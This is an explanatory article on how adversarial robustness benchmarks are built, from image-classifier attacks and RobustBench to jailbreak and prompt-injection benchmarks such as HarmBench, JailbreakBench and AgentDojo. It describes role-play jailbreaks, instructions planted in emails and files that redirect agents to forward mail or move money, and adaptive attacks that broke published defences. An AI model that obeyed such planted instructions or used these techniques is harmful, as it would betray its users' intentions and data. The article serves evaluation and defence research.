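# How to design adversarial robustness benchmarks: realistic threat models, deployable attacks and computational budgets

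## What does an adversarial robustness benchmark measure?

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine-learning system keeps working when someone is trying to make it fail. Ordinary benchmarks score a model on inputs that nobody chose to cause errors, such as photographs with known labels. In an adversarial benchmark, the testers act as attackers. They search for inputs on which the model goes wrong, under rules about what an attacker may do, and count how often they succeed. A shared test is meant to make results comparable. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, complain that results in this field are routinely incomparable because papers use different assumptions and methods.

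### Attacks, defences and threat models

Much of the field's method comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing it in a way a person can hardly see, and that the same change could fool another network trained on different pictures. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. In a common illustration, which also appears in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a photograph of a panda but mislabels a copy that looks identical.

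An attack is a procedure for finding such inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a very simple one and gives a reason why it works. Suppose a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights. The total can be large because the effects add up across many inputs, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. For a deep network, the attacker computes which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's error, then moves every pixel one step in its direction.

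Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on a network that reads handwritten digits, and the network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures. They also tried a defence, meaning any change to a system that aims to make attacks fail. They used adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures with their correct labels to the training data, and it cut the error under the same quick attack to 17.9%. An attacker who spent more time might have caused many more errors.

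A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and so determines which attacks count as fair. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without one, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false. For example, an attacker allowed to replace a photograph of a panda with one of a cat can change the label without exposing any flaw in the classifier. Image researchers therefore usually limit the perturbation, for example by allowing no pixel value to change by more than 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels. Other domains need different rules. In malware detection, the attacker wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless and has little use for the opposite error. The attacker may change the program a great deal, as long as it still does its damage.

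The attacker's knowledge matters as much. A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients (the directions of change just described), as does anyone who downloads an openly published model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, like a customer of a chatbot service. Some attackers have a level of access between these two.

Language models brought two further kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to give help that it is meant to refuse, say by wrapping a request for a defamatory article in a role-play. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for its user, such as an email with instructions to forward the user's correspondence to a stranger. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) say that a jailbreak defeats the intentions of the model's designer,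 while a prompt injection defeats those of the user. Vassilev and colleagues call the second kind of attack "indirect prompt injection".

Text prompts have no natural counterpart to the pixel limit. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that an image attack is interesting only if the picture still shows the same thing, whereas instructions for building a weapon are unwelcome whatever the user typed to get them. So researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

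### The parts of a benchmark

Adversarial robustness benchmarks mostly report two metrics. Robust accuracy, used for classifiers, is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate (ASR), used mostly for language models, is the share of attack goals that the attacker achieves with the resources allowed. If an attacker tries to obtain 200 kinds of forbidden help and gets 108, the ASR is 54%.

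Neither number means much alone. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, notes that jailbreak estimates depend on the full evaluation process, and that existing benchmarks differ in the behaviours they count as harmful, the attacks, the systems under test and the scoring. A benchmark has to specify six things: the tasks, the threat model, the attacks, the attacker budget (the resources the simulated attacker may use), the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, and the rules for reporting. The table lists these for the main public leaderboard for image classifiers, described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), and for a jailbreak evaluation in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026).

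| Part | Image classifiers: Croce and colleagues | Chat models: Ehghaghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Label pictures from three standard collections | Refuse 200 harmful requests from one collection and 100 from another |
| Threat model | White-box attacker; for small pictures, at most 8/255 per pixel in the best-known setting | User seeking forbidden help; white-box for one attack, black-box for two |
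| Attacks | AutoAttack, a fixed set of four | Gradient search, rewriting by a second model, ready-made templates |
| Attacker budget | No separate limit; the attacks' own settings fix the effort | Up to 10 queries per request, with computation counted |
| Judge | Comparison with the correct label | A language model that reads each reply |
| Reporting rules | Ordinary accuracy beside robust accuracy, plus the lowest figure from any other attack | ASR and computation needed to reach 50% success, over ten repeated runs |

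### Why the score is only an upper bound

Ordinary accuracy is an average, and a few hundred or a few thousand test inputs estimate it well. Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the model is right for every change that the threat model allows. Under a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a small picture can take up to 17 values, so the picture has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, which is too many to check. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard (roughly, no known method is fast in every case) under the usual distance limits, even for a network with one layer. Testers instead run attacks, which try only some of the permitted inputs.

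If an attack finds an allowed change to an image that makes the model misclassify it, the model is not robust on that image. A failed attack does not prove that the model is robust there, because the attack may have missed a change that would work. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an ordinary accuracy of 90%. Attack A finds permitted changes that make the model mislabel 300 of the 900, which leaves 600 and a score of 60%. Attack B searches differently and succeeds on 250 of the 900, including 170 on which A had already succeeded. Together the attacks succeed on 380 images, so 520 remain and the score drops to 52%. The score fell because the testers found more of the model's errors, not because the model changed. A third attack could lower the score again but could not raise it.

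The example also shows why testers must count image by image. Attack B alone would give a score of 65%. Averaging that with A's 60% gives 62.5%, which is higher than the score before anyone ran B. This is absurd because an attacker would use whichever attack works on each image. Carlini and colleagues therefore tell testers to count an input as broken if any attack breaks it. AutoAttack runs each later attack only on the images that survived the earlier ones. In the example, B would then face 600 images instead of 900 and still break the 80 that A could not.

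Real gaps can be far larger than eight points. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), an ordinarily trained classifier has an accuracy of 95.09% on unaltered pictures. Its accuracy falls to 21.11% under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with a limit of 8/255, and to 0.00% under an attack that takes many small steps. A tester who ran only the one-step attack would have overestimated the model's accuracy under attack by about 21 points.

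For language models, a measured ASR is instead a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because it counts the attacker's successes. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had ASRs near zero in their original evaluations, with methods tuned to each defence. The ASR rose above 90% for most of them. One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks trusted text so that the model can tell it apart from planted instructions. A fixed set of known prompt injections succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but a search adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

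A bound in the opposite direction does exist for classifiers. Certified methods prove that no permitted change can alter the label of a given picture, so the share of correctly labelled pictures with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Putting the pieces in order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy ≤ ordinary accuracy

Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their leaderboard because certificates often severely underestimate robustness, while the bound from attacks is typically much closer to the true value.

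The inequality applies to the particular test inputs, and a fresh sample of pictures could score somewhat higher or lower by chance. It also assumes that every counted success is real. For images, this is easy to verify by checking that the change is within the limit and the label is wrong. For jailbreaks, Rando and colleagues observe that many judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even if the content is harmless. Such a judge can push ASR above its true value.

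Robustness and ordinary accuracy can also conflict. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 hardened image classifiers with ordinary ones. On unaltered pictures, the hardened classifiers' accuracy was on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model, depending on the comparison. Similarly, a chat model that refuses every request would be perfectly robust to jailbreaks but useless. A benchmark therefore needs to report ordinary performance alongside robustness.

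### Three things called a budget

The literature uses the word "budget" for three different quantities, sometimes within one paper.

- The **perturbation limit** is how far the attacker may change an input, such as 8/255 per pixel. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses "attack budget" in this sense.
- The **attacker budget** is what the simulated attacker may spend, in queries, computation, money or time.
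- The **evaluation cost** is what the testers spend to run the benchmark.

Croce and colleagues use "budget" both for the perturbation limit of 8/255 ("fixed budgets") and for the computation that testing requires ("reasonable computational budget"). "Query budget" is also ambiguous. Ehghaghi and colleagues use it for a limit on the attacker, whereas *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) uses it for the number of queries practitioners make in an evaluation, which they can reduce if they accept a looser estimate.

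The jailbreak evaluation in the table shows that the perturbation limit, the attacker's computation and the time needed to run the evaluation are separate quantities. It has no perturbation limit, since the attacker may write anything. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of the requests. Against one model with eight billion parameters, templates needed about 26 trillion arithmetic operations per request and gradient search about 504 trillion. Each evaluation run took half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor for the attacks that needed less computation, and three to ten hours for gradient search.

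Confusing the perturbation limit, the attacker's budget and the testers' compute leads to wrong conclusions, because changing each has a different effect. Raising the perturbation limit changes what the benchmark measures, and *Adversarial Frontiers* reports that moving away from the leaderboard's standard limit reorders nearly every defence. Raising the attacker's budget represents a richer or more determined opponent. Giving the testers more compute, with the limit and the opponent held fixed, only brings the estimate closer to the truth. A perturbation limit also can't stand in for an attacker's costs. *FraudBench* (2026), which tests fraud and credit-risk models, lets the attacker shift each standardised feature by up to 0.1 and warns that this doesn't fully model what an attack would cost a fraudster. Changing one entry in a transaction record might be free and changing another might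 require a forged document, although both count as the same distance.

### Three reasons for testing

How to set these quantities depends on why anyone is measuring. Carlini and colleagues give three common reasons.

The most obvious reason to measure robustness is security. For this purpose, the threat model should describe someone who stands to gain from attacking the system, such as a spammer with no access to the filter's code. Even a much-repeated scenario may not meet this requirement. Carlini and colleagues remark that altering road signs to fool self-driving cars may matter little in practice, since few people have a financial motive to do it.

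Another reason is worst-case reliability, which matters even when no one is attacking the system. Random testing can hardly distinguish a system that fails once in a billion uses from one that never fails, since a million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. A deliberate search may find one quickly, and if a strong search finds none, that is good evidence that the system won't fail by chance either. The attack is then a way to measure reliability, so white-box access makes sense even if no real attacker would have it.

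The remaining reason is to compare classifiers with human perception. Image classifiers can match people on ordinary test pictures and then drop to random guessing after changes that people barely notice, which suggests that classifiers recognise things differently from people. However, people shown pictures very briefly also appear vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

Rando and colleagues reduce the list to two purposes, real-world security and scientific understanding, and want every paper to state which purpose it serves. That seems right, because the same test can be good for one and poor for the other. Limits on how much an attacker can change pixels are the clearest example. Carlini and colleagues concede that these limits match real threats badly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too. The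 test therefore gives strong evidence of a problem when a model fails, but only weak evidence of security when it passes.

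## How does the standard image benchmark work?

RobustBench, the leaderboard for image classifiers that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, is the most developed attempt at a common test. Researchers submit a trained classifier along with a public paper about it, and the maintainers run the same attacks on every entry. The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, which has small colour pictures in ten classes, including 10,000 for testing. Other rankings use CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

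### How far the attacker may change a picture

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for the brightness of each colour at each point. Call this list x and the attacker's change δ. RobustBench limits the size of δ in one of two ways:

- The **l-infinity limit** caps the largest change to any single number: max |δᵢ| ≤ ε. The leaderboard sets ε to 8/255 for the two CIFAR collections and 4/255 for ImageNet.
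- The **l-2 limit** caps the overall distance between the two pictures: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …) ≤ ε. For CIFAR-10, ε is 0.5.

The l-2 limit lets an attacker change one number by half the full brightness range if the rest stay the same. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR picture, each can change by only about 0.009, or a little over two brightness levels. The l-infinity limit rules out the single large change but lets the attacker shift every number by eight levels at once, an l-2 distance of about 1.74.

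Croce and colleagues took the values of ε from earlier papers. Those values were chosen to leave a picture's true label unchanged.

### Projected gradient descent

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The attacker looks for a permitted change that puts a wrong class on top. As an optimisation problem, this is usually written:

maximise L(g(x + δ), c), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

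Here g(x + δ) is the list of scores, c is the correct class and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under the chosen limit. L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. The most common choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The attacker wants to change the label, but uses the loss because it changes gradually, so it can show which small changes bring the label closer to flipping. The label itself can't show this because it flips all at once.

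Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular way to search for a solution. Despite the name, the attack climbs, since it tries to make the loss as large as possible. Under an l-infinity limit it works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture or from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every number one small step in the direction that raises the loss.
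4. Project: if a number has left the permitted range, put it back at the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

If a pixel value starts at brightness level 100, with a limit of 8 levels and a step of 2, it may range from 92 to 108. Four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. PGD computes a new gradient after each step, so it can change direction between steps, whereas the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues uses only the gradient at the original picture.

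PGD can still fail badly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces many failures to two choices that testers make. One is the step size, which strongly affects the result and has no single value that suits every model. Running the attack for longer doesn't solve the problem, because the loss usually levels off after a few iterations.

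The other is the loss. Suppose a classifier gives three classes scores of 10, 7 and 4, and the first is correct. Its probability for the correct class is about 95%. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it brings the probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, and the model looks robust. Croce and Hein found something like this in a published CIFAR-10 model. An improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss only reduced the model's accuracy from 81.30% on unaltered pictures to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

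### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid these failures without manual tuning for each model. Two of its four attacks use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the perturbation limit. At preset checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. This schedule lets the attack explore the permitted region with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

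The first Auto-PGD attack uses cross-entropy as its loss. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which is the negative of a fraction. The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 7 and 4, the loss is -3/6, or -0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. AutoAttack uses a variant of DLR that targets nine wrong classes in turn.

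The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that doesn't use gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that move the model's scores toward a wrong label, for up to 5,000 queries.

The last column of the table shows each attack's worst result across the 49 models Croce and Hein tested. This is the largest gap between the robust accuracy measured with that attack and the lowest measured with any of the four attacks on the same model.

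| Attack | What it adds | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | The strongest of the four on defences with random parts | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD with DLR | Still works when extreme confidence wipes out the cross-entropy gradient | Under 12 points |
| FAB | Breaks some pictures that both Auto-PGD attacks miss | 59 points |
| Square Attack | Needs no gradients; the strongest on handwritten digits | 70 points |

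The 89 points come from a model on which Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left an accuracy of 89.48%, while the DLR version reduced it to 0%. On another model, k-Winners-Take-All, FAB did not change the prediction for any correctly classified image, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Anyone relying on a single attack would have badly overestimated the robustness of at least one of these models. Combining the attacks helped even where two of them did about equally well. On one defence, the best single attack left an accuracy of 29.10%, and all four together left 26.93%.

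Running the attacks in sequence reduces computing time. Croce and colleagues needed 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to test a fairly large CIFAR-10 network. When they repeated the test with four random seeds, the score varied by only about 0.02 percentage points.

The fixed settings mattered because researchers who proposed a defence had normally chosen the settings of the attacks on it. Poor settings produce a high robust accuracy, which is easy to mistake for a good defence. Croce and Hein observed that even researchers who tried to follow the published guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could choose poor settings, and they blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning.

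### What re-evaluation did to published figures

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of the 49 models. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 points for eight of those. The robust accuracy of one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.25% to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original paper's. That paper's evaluation ran PGD for 200 rounds from 180 starting points, which took far more computation than AutoAttack.

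The corrections also changed which ideas looked promising. Adversarial Interpolation Training, from 2019, had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, which fell to 36.45% after correction. Plain adversarial training with PGD, from 2018 or earlier, fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The newer method had seemed more than 20 points better than the older one but was about 8 points worse.

### Which defences the leaderboard excludes

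AutoAttack works better on some kinds of model than others, so RobustBench accepts only classifiers on which AutoAttack's results are likely to be reliable. It excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, for example because they round each input to a few coarse levels. With this rounding, a small change to the picture usually doesn't affect the output, so the gradient doesn't show how to change the picture, and testers have to use weaker searches.

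RobustBench also excludes classifiers with random components. These may label the same image differently on different runs, so robust accuracy needs another definition, and the randomness interferes with attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) tested a defence that injects random noise into the network. The defended network's accuracy was 79.7% under an attack that estimates gradients from queries, but 23.5% under a white-box attack adapted to the randomness.

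RobustBench also excludes classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each picture before labelling it, because calculating gradients through that process is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences, unless they come with a proof, often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. Testing them properly takes attacks designed for the particular defence, which RobustBench says is very time-consuming and by definition impossible to standardise. Croce and colleagues concede that the exclusions could discourage some lines of research, and that randomness can sometimes really help. They say they will lift the restrictions once a reliable standard test exists. Excluding these defences seems sensible for a leaderboard, provided that nobody takes a defence's absence as evidence that it doesn't work.

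AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of some models that satisfy the rules, so it prints a warning if Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points after the gradient attacks have finished. Square Attack is a black-box attack and has less information than the gradient attacks, so if it succeeds where they fail, the gradients are probably misleading. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All, which AutoAttack scored at 18.50%. Croce and colleagues got 7.40% by running Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one.

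### Where the leaderboard stands

On 2 April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended classifiers for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The top one had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. It is a large network from a 2024 paper, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best entry from 2021 has 66.56% robust accuracy.

Progress on this ranking seems to have slowed, or at least submissions have, since the newest entries date from 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the same model first. Scores are much lower on CIFAR-100, where the best model on RobustBench had 42.66% on 3 April 2026. For ImageNet, Bunzel reports an average of 46.69% over 30 models at the smaller limit of 4/255.

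AutoAttack remains the usual tool. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September, still describes it as the standard. But the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and it ranks models by that figure. The difference matters most for defences that add a component to an existing robust model. Four entries on the CIFAR leaderboards can be compared directly with the model underneath:

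| Added component and collection | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, on a 2021 CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

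In all four cases, AutoAttack showed an improvement that a better-fitted attack removed. For MeanSparse, which filters the network's internal signals, the testers replaced the gradient of the added component with an approximation. For the Neural ODE block, they added attack images prepared on the original model. The leaderboard marks AutoAttack's score as potentially unreliable for the Neural ODE entry but not for the MeanSparse ones, so the automatic warning misses some overestimates. Readers who look only at the AutoAttack column can get the ranking wrong. Bunzel, for example, names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%.

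*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points to a similar weakness with ensemble defences, which combine several models. It cites research in which combined attacks like AutoAttack still considerably overestimated the robustness of these defences.

Researchers also sometimes run only part of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB, which its authors found much less effective on their models, and uses a quarter of the test images. Its scores are about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's, which is more than the gap between some neighbouring entries.

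### Are the attacks too easy to detect?

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (Lorenz, Straßel et al., 2022) argues that the leaderboard's standard setting is unrealistically strong, because an l-infinity change of 8/255 leaves such clear traces that a deployed system could filter out the altered images.

To show this, they attacked an ordinarily trained network and built a detector to catch the altered pictures. The detector uses a Fourier transform to break a picture down into fine and coarse patterns, then a simple classifier to decide whether someone has tampered with it. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every picture, but the better version of the detector caught all of them. DeepFool and Carlini & Wagner, two older attacks that look for the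 smallest change that will fool the network, also succeeded in fooling it every time, and the detector missed 53% of DeepFool's pictures and 43% of Carlini & Wagner's.

The second part of the objection concerns image resolution. On ImageNet images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, the detector missed 11% of the images altered by AutoAttack, and at 64 by 64 it missed only 4.3%. At both sizes, it missed about half of those altered by DeepFool. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images may not carry over to practical applications with larger ones.

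The detector is less impressive than the miss rates suggest. The published figures imply that it also raised false alarms on about 8% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures and a third of clean 32-by-32 ImageNet pictures, assuming the test had equal numbers of clean and altered pictures. A second detector, which also uses the network's internal signals, made very few errors of either kind on ImageNet.

A bigger problem is that none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection. AutoAttack searches for any misclassified picture within the limit, and Auto-PGD's objective doesn't reward staying below the limit. An attacker who knew about the detector would search for pictures that fool both it and the classifier, and the experiment doesn't show how hard those would be to find.

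Using an undefended network also favours attacks that minimise the change. Dong and colleagues found that an iterative attack needed a median change of only 0.002 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network, but 0.030 to fool an adversarially trained one, which is close to the limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). Against the kind of model that the leaderboard ranks, these attacks would therefore often have to make changes about as large as AutoAttack's, and would probably lose much of their advantage in stealth.

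Lorenz and colleagues show that detection gets easier as images get larger. They did not rank any defences at two resolutions, so it is still unknown whether the leaderboard's order would change with resolution. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 correlates with robust accuracy on several related datasets, but that is evidence about different images rather than larger ones.

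RobustBench's defenders can also argue that the perturbation limit was never meant to represent a real attacker. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient" and accept that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in use. Carlini and colleagues defend such limits in much the same way. A shared limit also lets researchers compare training methods they would otherwise test under different rules. Croce and colleagues think the limit can be realistic where an attacker can feed in a digital image directly, but say that attacks in the physical world usually look very different.

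This reply works for a leaderboard that compares training methods. But if a company wants to know whether its image filter will withstand spammers, Lorenz and colleagues are right that the test should include any detectors the company runs.

### Curves instead of single scores

The 8/255 limit is only a convention, and a model's score there doesn't measure how it behaves at other limits. Dong and colleagues therefore tested 16 models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, with 15 attacks and plotted the results as two kinds of curve.

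The first curve shows accuracy against the perturbation limit. For each picture, the testers find the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds. If that limit is 0.04, the picture counts as correct below 0.04 and as wrong at 0.04 and above. The accuracy at each limit is the share of pictures that count as correct there.

Such curves can cross. Dong and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that explicitly balances ordinary accuracy against robustness. Under white-box attack, TRADES was more accurate at a limit of 0.05 and less accurate at 0.15, so benchmarks that used only one of these limits would give different rankings depending on which they used. Both limits are well above 8/255, where TRADES was clearly ahead, with 56.8% against 48.3% under one iterative attack. The crossing therefore doesn't change the standard ranking, but it does mean that TRADES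 is more robust only up to some size of change.

The second graph plots accuracy against the attack's strength, measured in rounds or queries, with the limit fixed. If one model's accuracy falls to zero after 10 rounds and another's after 100, both have a robust accuracy of zero, but the second takes more effort to attack. RobustBench's single score doesn't show this difference because its attacks always run with the same settings.

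Curves are harder to rank than single numbers, which is presumably why leaderboards don't use them, but they help check whether an attack works. At an l-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. If measured accuracy is still high at that limit, the attack is faulty. The iterative attacks passed this check in Dong and colleagues' white-box tests on CIFAR-10, where every model's accuracy fell to zero as the limit grew.

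## What do language-model benchmarks fix and leave open?

Designers of language-model benchmarks can't hold as much constant as RobustBench does. A reply can be partly harmful, and an attack can reach a tool-using model through the material it reads. Designers have to choose what to fix, and their choices differ so much that attack success rates from two benchmarks usually can't be compared.

### The jailbreak designs of 2024

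Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated jailbreaking, and concluded that the papers' results were essentially incomparable. Their own benchmark has 510 harmful requests of four kinds:

- 200 standard requests, each a short self-contained text
- 100 requests for copyrighted text
- 100 contextual requests, each with background material, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to mislead
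- 110 requests that come with an image

HarmBench includes contextual requests because a model does little extra harm by repeating what a search engine would find. One of the researchers used Google to try to satisfy 20 requests from each of three collections. This worked for half of those from AdvBench, an older collection, and for none of HarmBench's contextual ones. The team also tried to leave out requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as to write encryption code.

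*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses 100 harmful requests in ten categories taken from OpenAI's usage policies. A little over half are new, and the rest come from older collections, including HarmBench. Each request has a harmless partner on the same topic. For example, one request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its partner asks for a description of businesses that have illegally used charitable donations.

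The two benchmarks differ most in how they treat attacks. Mazeika and colleagues ran a fixed set of 18 white-box and black-box attacks against 33 models. Each attack had a low success rate on at least one model, but all the models did badly against at least one attack. Within a family of models, size made no difference to robustness.

Chao and colleagues standardise the defences and the scoring but not the attacks, because they expect attacks to need adapting to each defence. Anyone may submit prompts produced by any method and with any settings, provided they declare the threat model. The main restrictions are that attackers may not change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or write the beginning of the model's reply.

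For each submission, JailbreakBench archives the prompts, the replies, the judge's verdicts, the attack's settings and the number of queries. Other researchers can then rerun the same prompts or apply a different judge to the stored replies. Mazeika and colleagues also released their jailbreak prompts. However, the query counts can leave out some of the queries an attack needed. A random search succeeded on 90% of requests against Llama 2 with an average of 25 queries, while a gradient search called GCG used 256,000 and succeeded on 3%. The figure of 25 excludes the queries used to prepare the random search's template and starting point.

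An archive of prompts also becomes a static attack set when someone reuses it. Chao and colleagues tested defences by replaying prompts made for the undefended model. In this test, SmoothLLM, which runs several randomly altered copies of each prompt, cut the GCG attack's success rate on one model from 80% to 4%. They warn that such results are only a lower bound on the attack's success rate.

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both use a language model as the judge. HarmBench uses a version of Llama 2 trained for the purpose, plus a program that checks for copyrighted passages, while JailbreakBench gives written instructions to Llama 3. Both teams wanted a judge with public weights, since a company can change or withdraw a closed model. Attackers who submit to JailbreakBench may not use its judge while preparing their prompts, because they might end up exploiting its mistakes.

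HarmBench and JailbreakBench could give different scores for the same attack on the same model for reasons unrelated to robustness. HarmBench lets the model write 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while JailbreakBench allows 150 by default. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could change the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30% under an older scoring method.

HarmBench also averages over prompts. If a method writes five prompts for each request and exactly one of the five works, its attack success rate is 20%, although an attacker who tried all five would get every request answered.

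The models tested in these first results are now old, but the benchmark designs are still in use. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents HarmBench as the standardised answer to earlier, inconsistent testing.

### Attacks on agents

A jailbreak benchmark needs only a request and a reply, but a prompt-injection benchmark needs a setting in which an agent (a model that uses tools for its user) reads material from other people. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four such settings: a Slack workspace, a travel agency, a bank, and an office with email, calendar and files.

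In the bank, for example, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in the file to send as much money as possible to another account. The agent reads both the bill and the planted instructions, then decides which payments to make.

The user writes the request, and the developer chooses the model, its tools and any defences. The attacker controls only the text at marked places where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The benchmark puts these places in data that the agent has to read for the task, so the attack success rate (ASR) is the chance that an attack succeeds once the planted text has reached the agent. A real attacker would first have to get the text into that data.

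The original version pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The collection has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

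A program decides whether an attack succeeded by inspecting the simulated environment before and after the agent's work, checking, for instance, whether money went to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because planted instructions that fool the agent might also fool the judge.

AgentDojo reports three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. An agent that pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker lowers the second figure and raises the third.

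HarmBench measures willingness, so a model that tries to write malware fails the test even if its code is broken. AgentDojo's check measures whether the agent completes the attacker's task, so an agent that tries and fails counts as secure. In AgentDojo's first tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often couldn't carry out the attacker's instructions. AgentDojo can correct for this by giving the agent the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests. If an agent completes only 40% of these requests for its own user, an attack success rate of 30% is close to the most that any attack could achieve.

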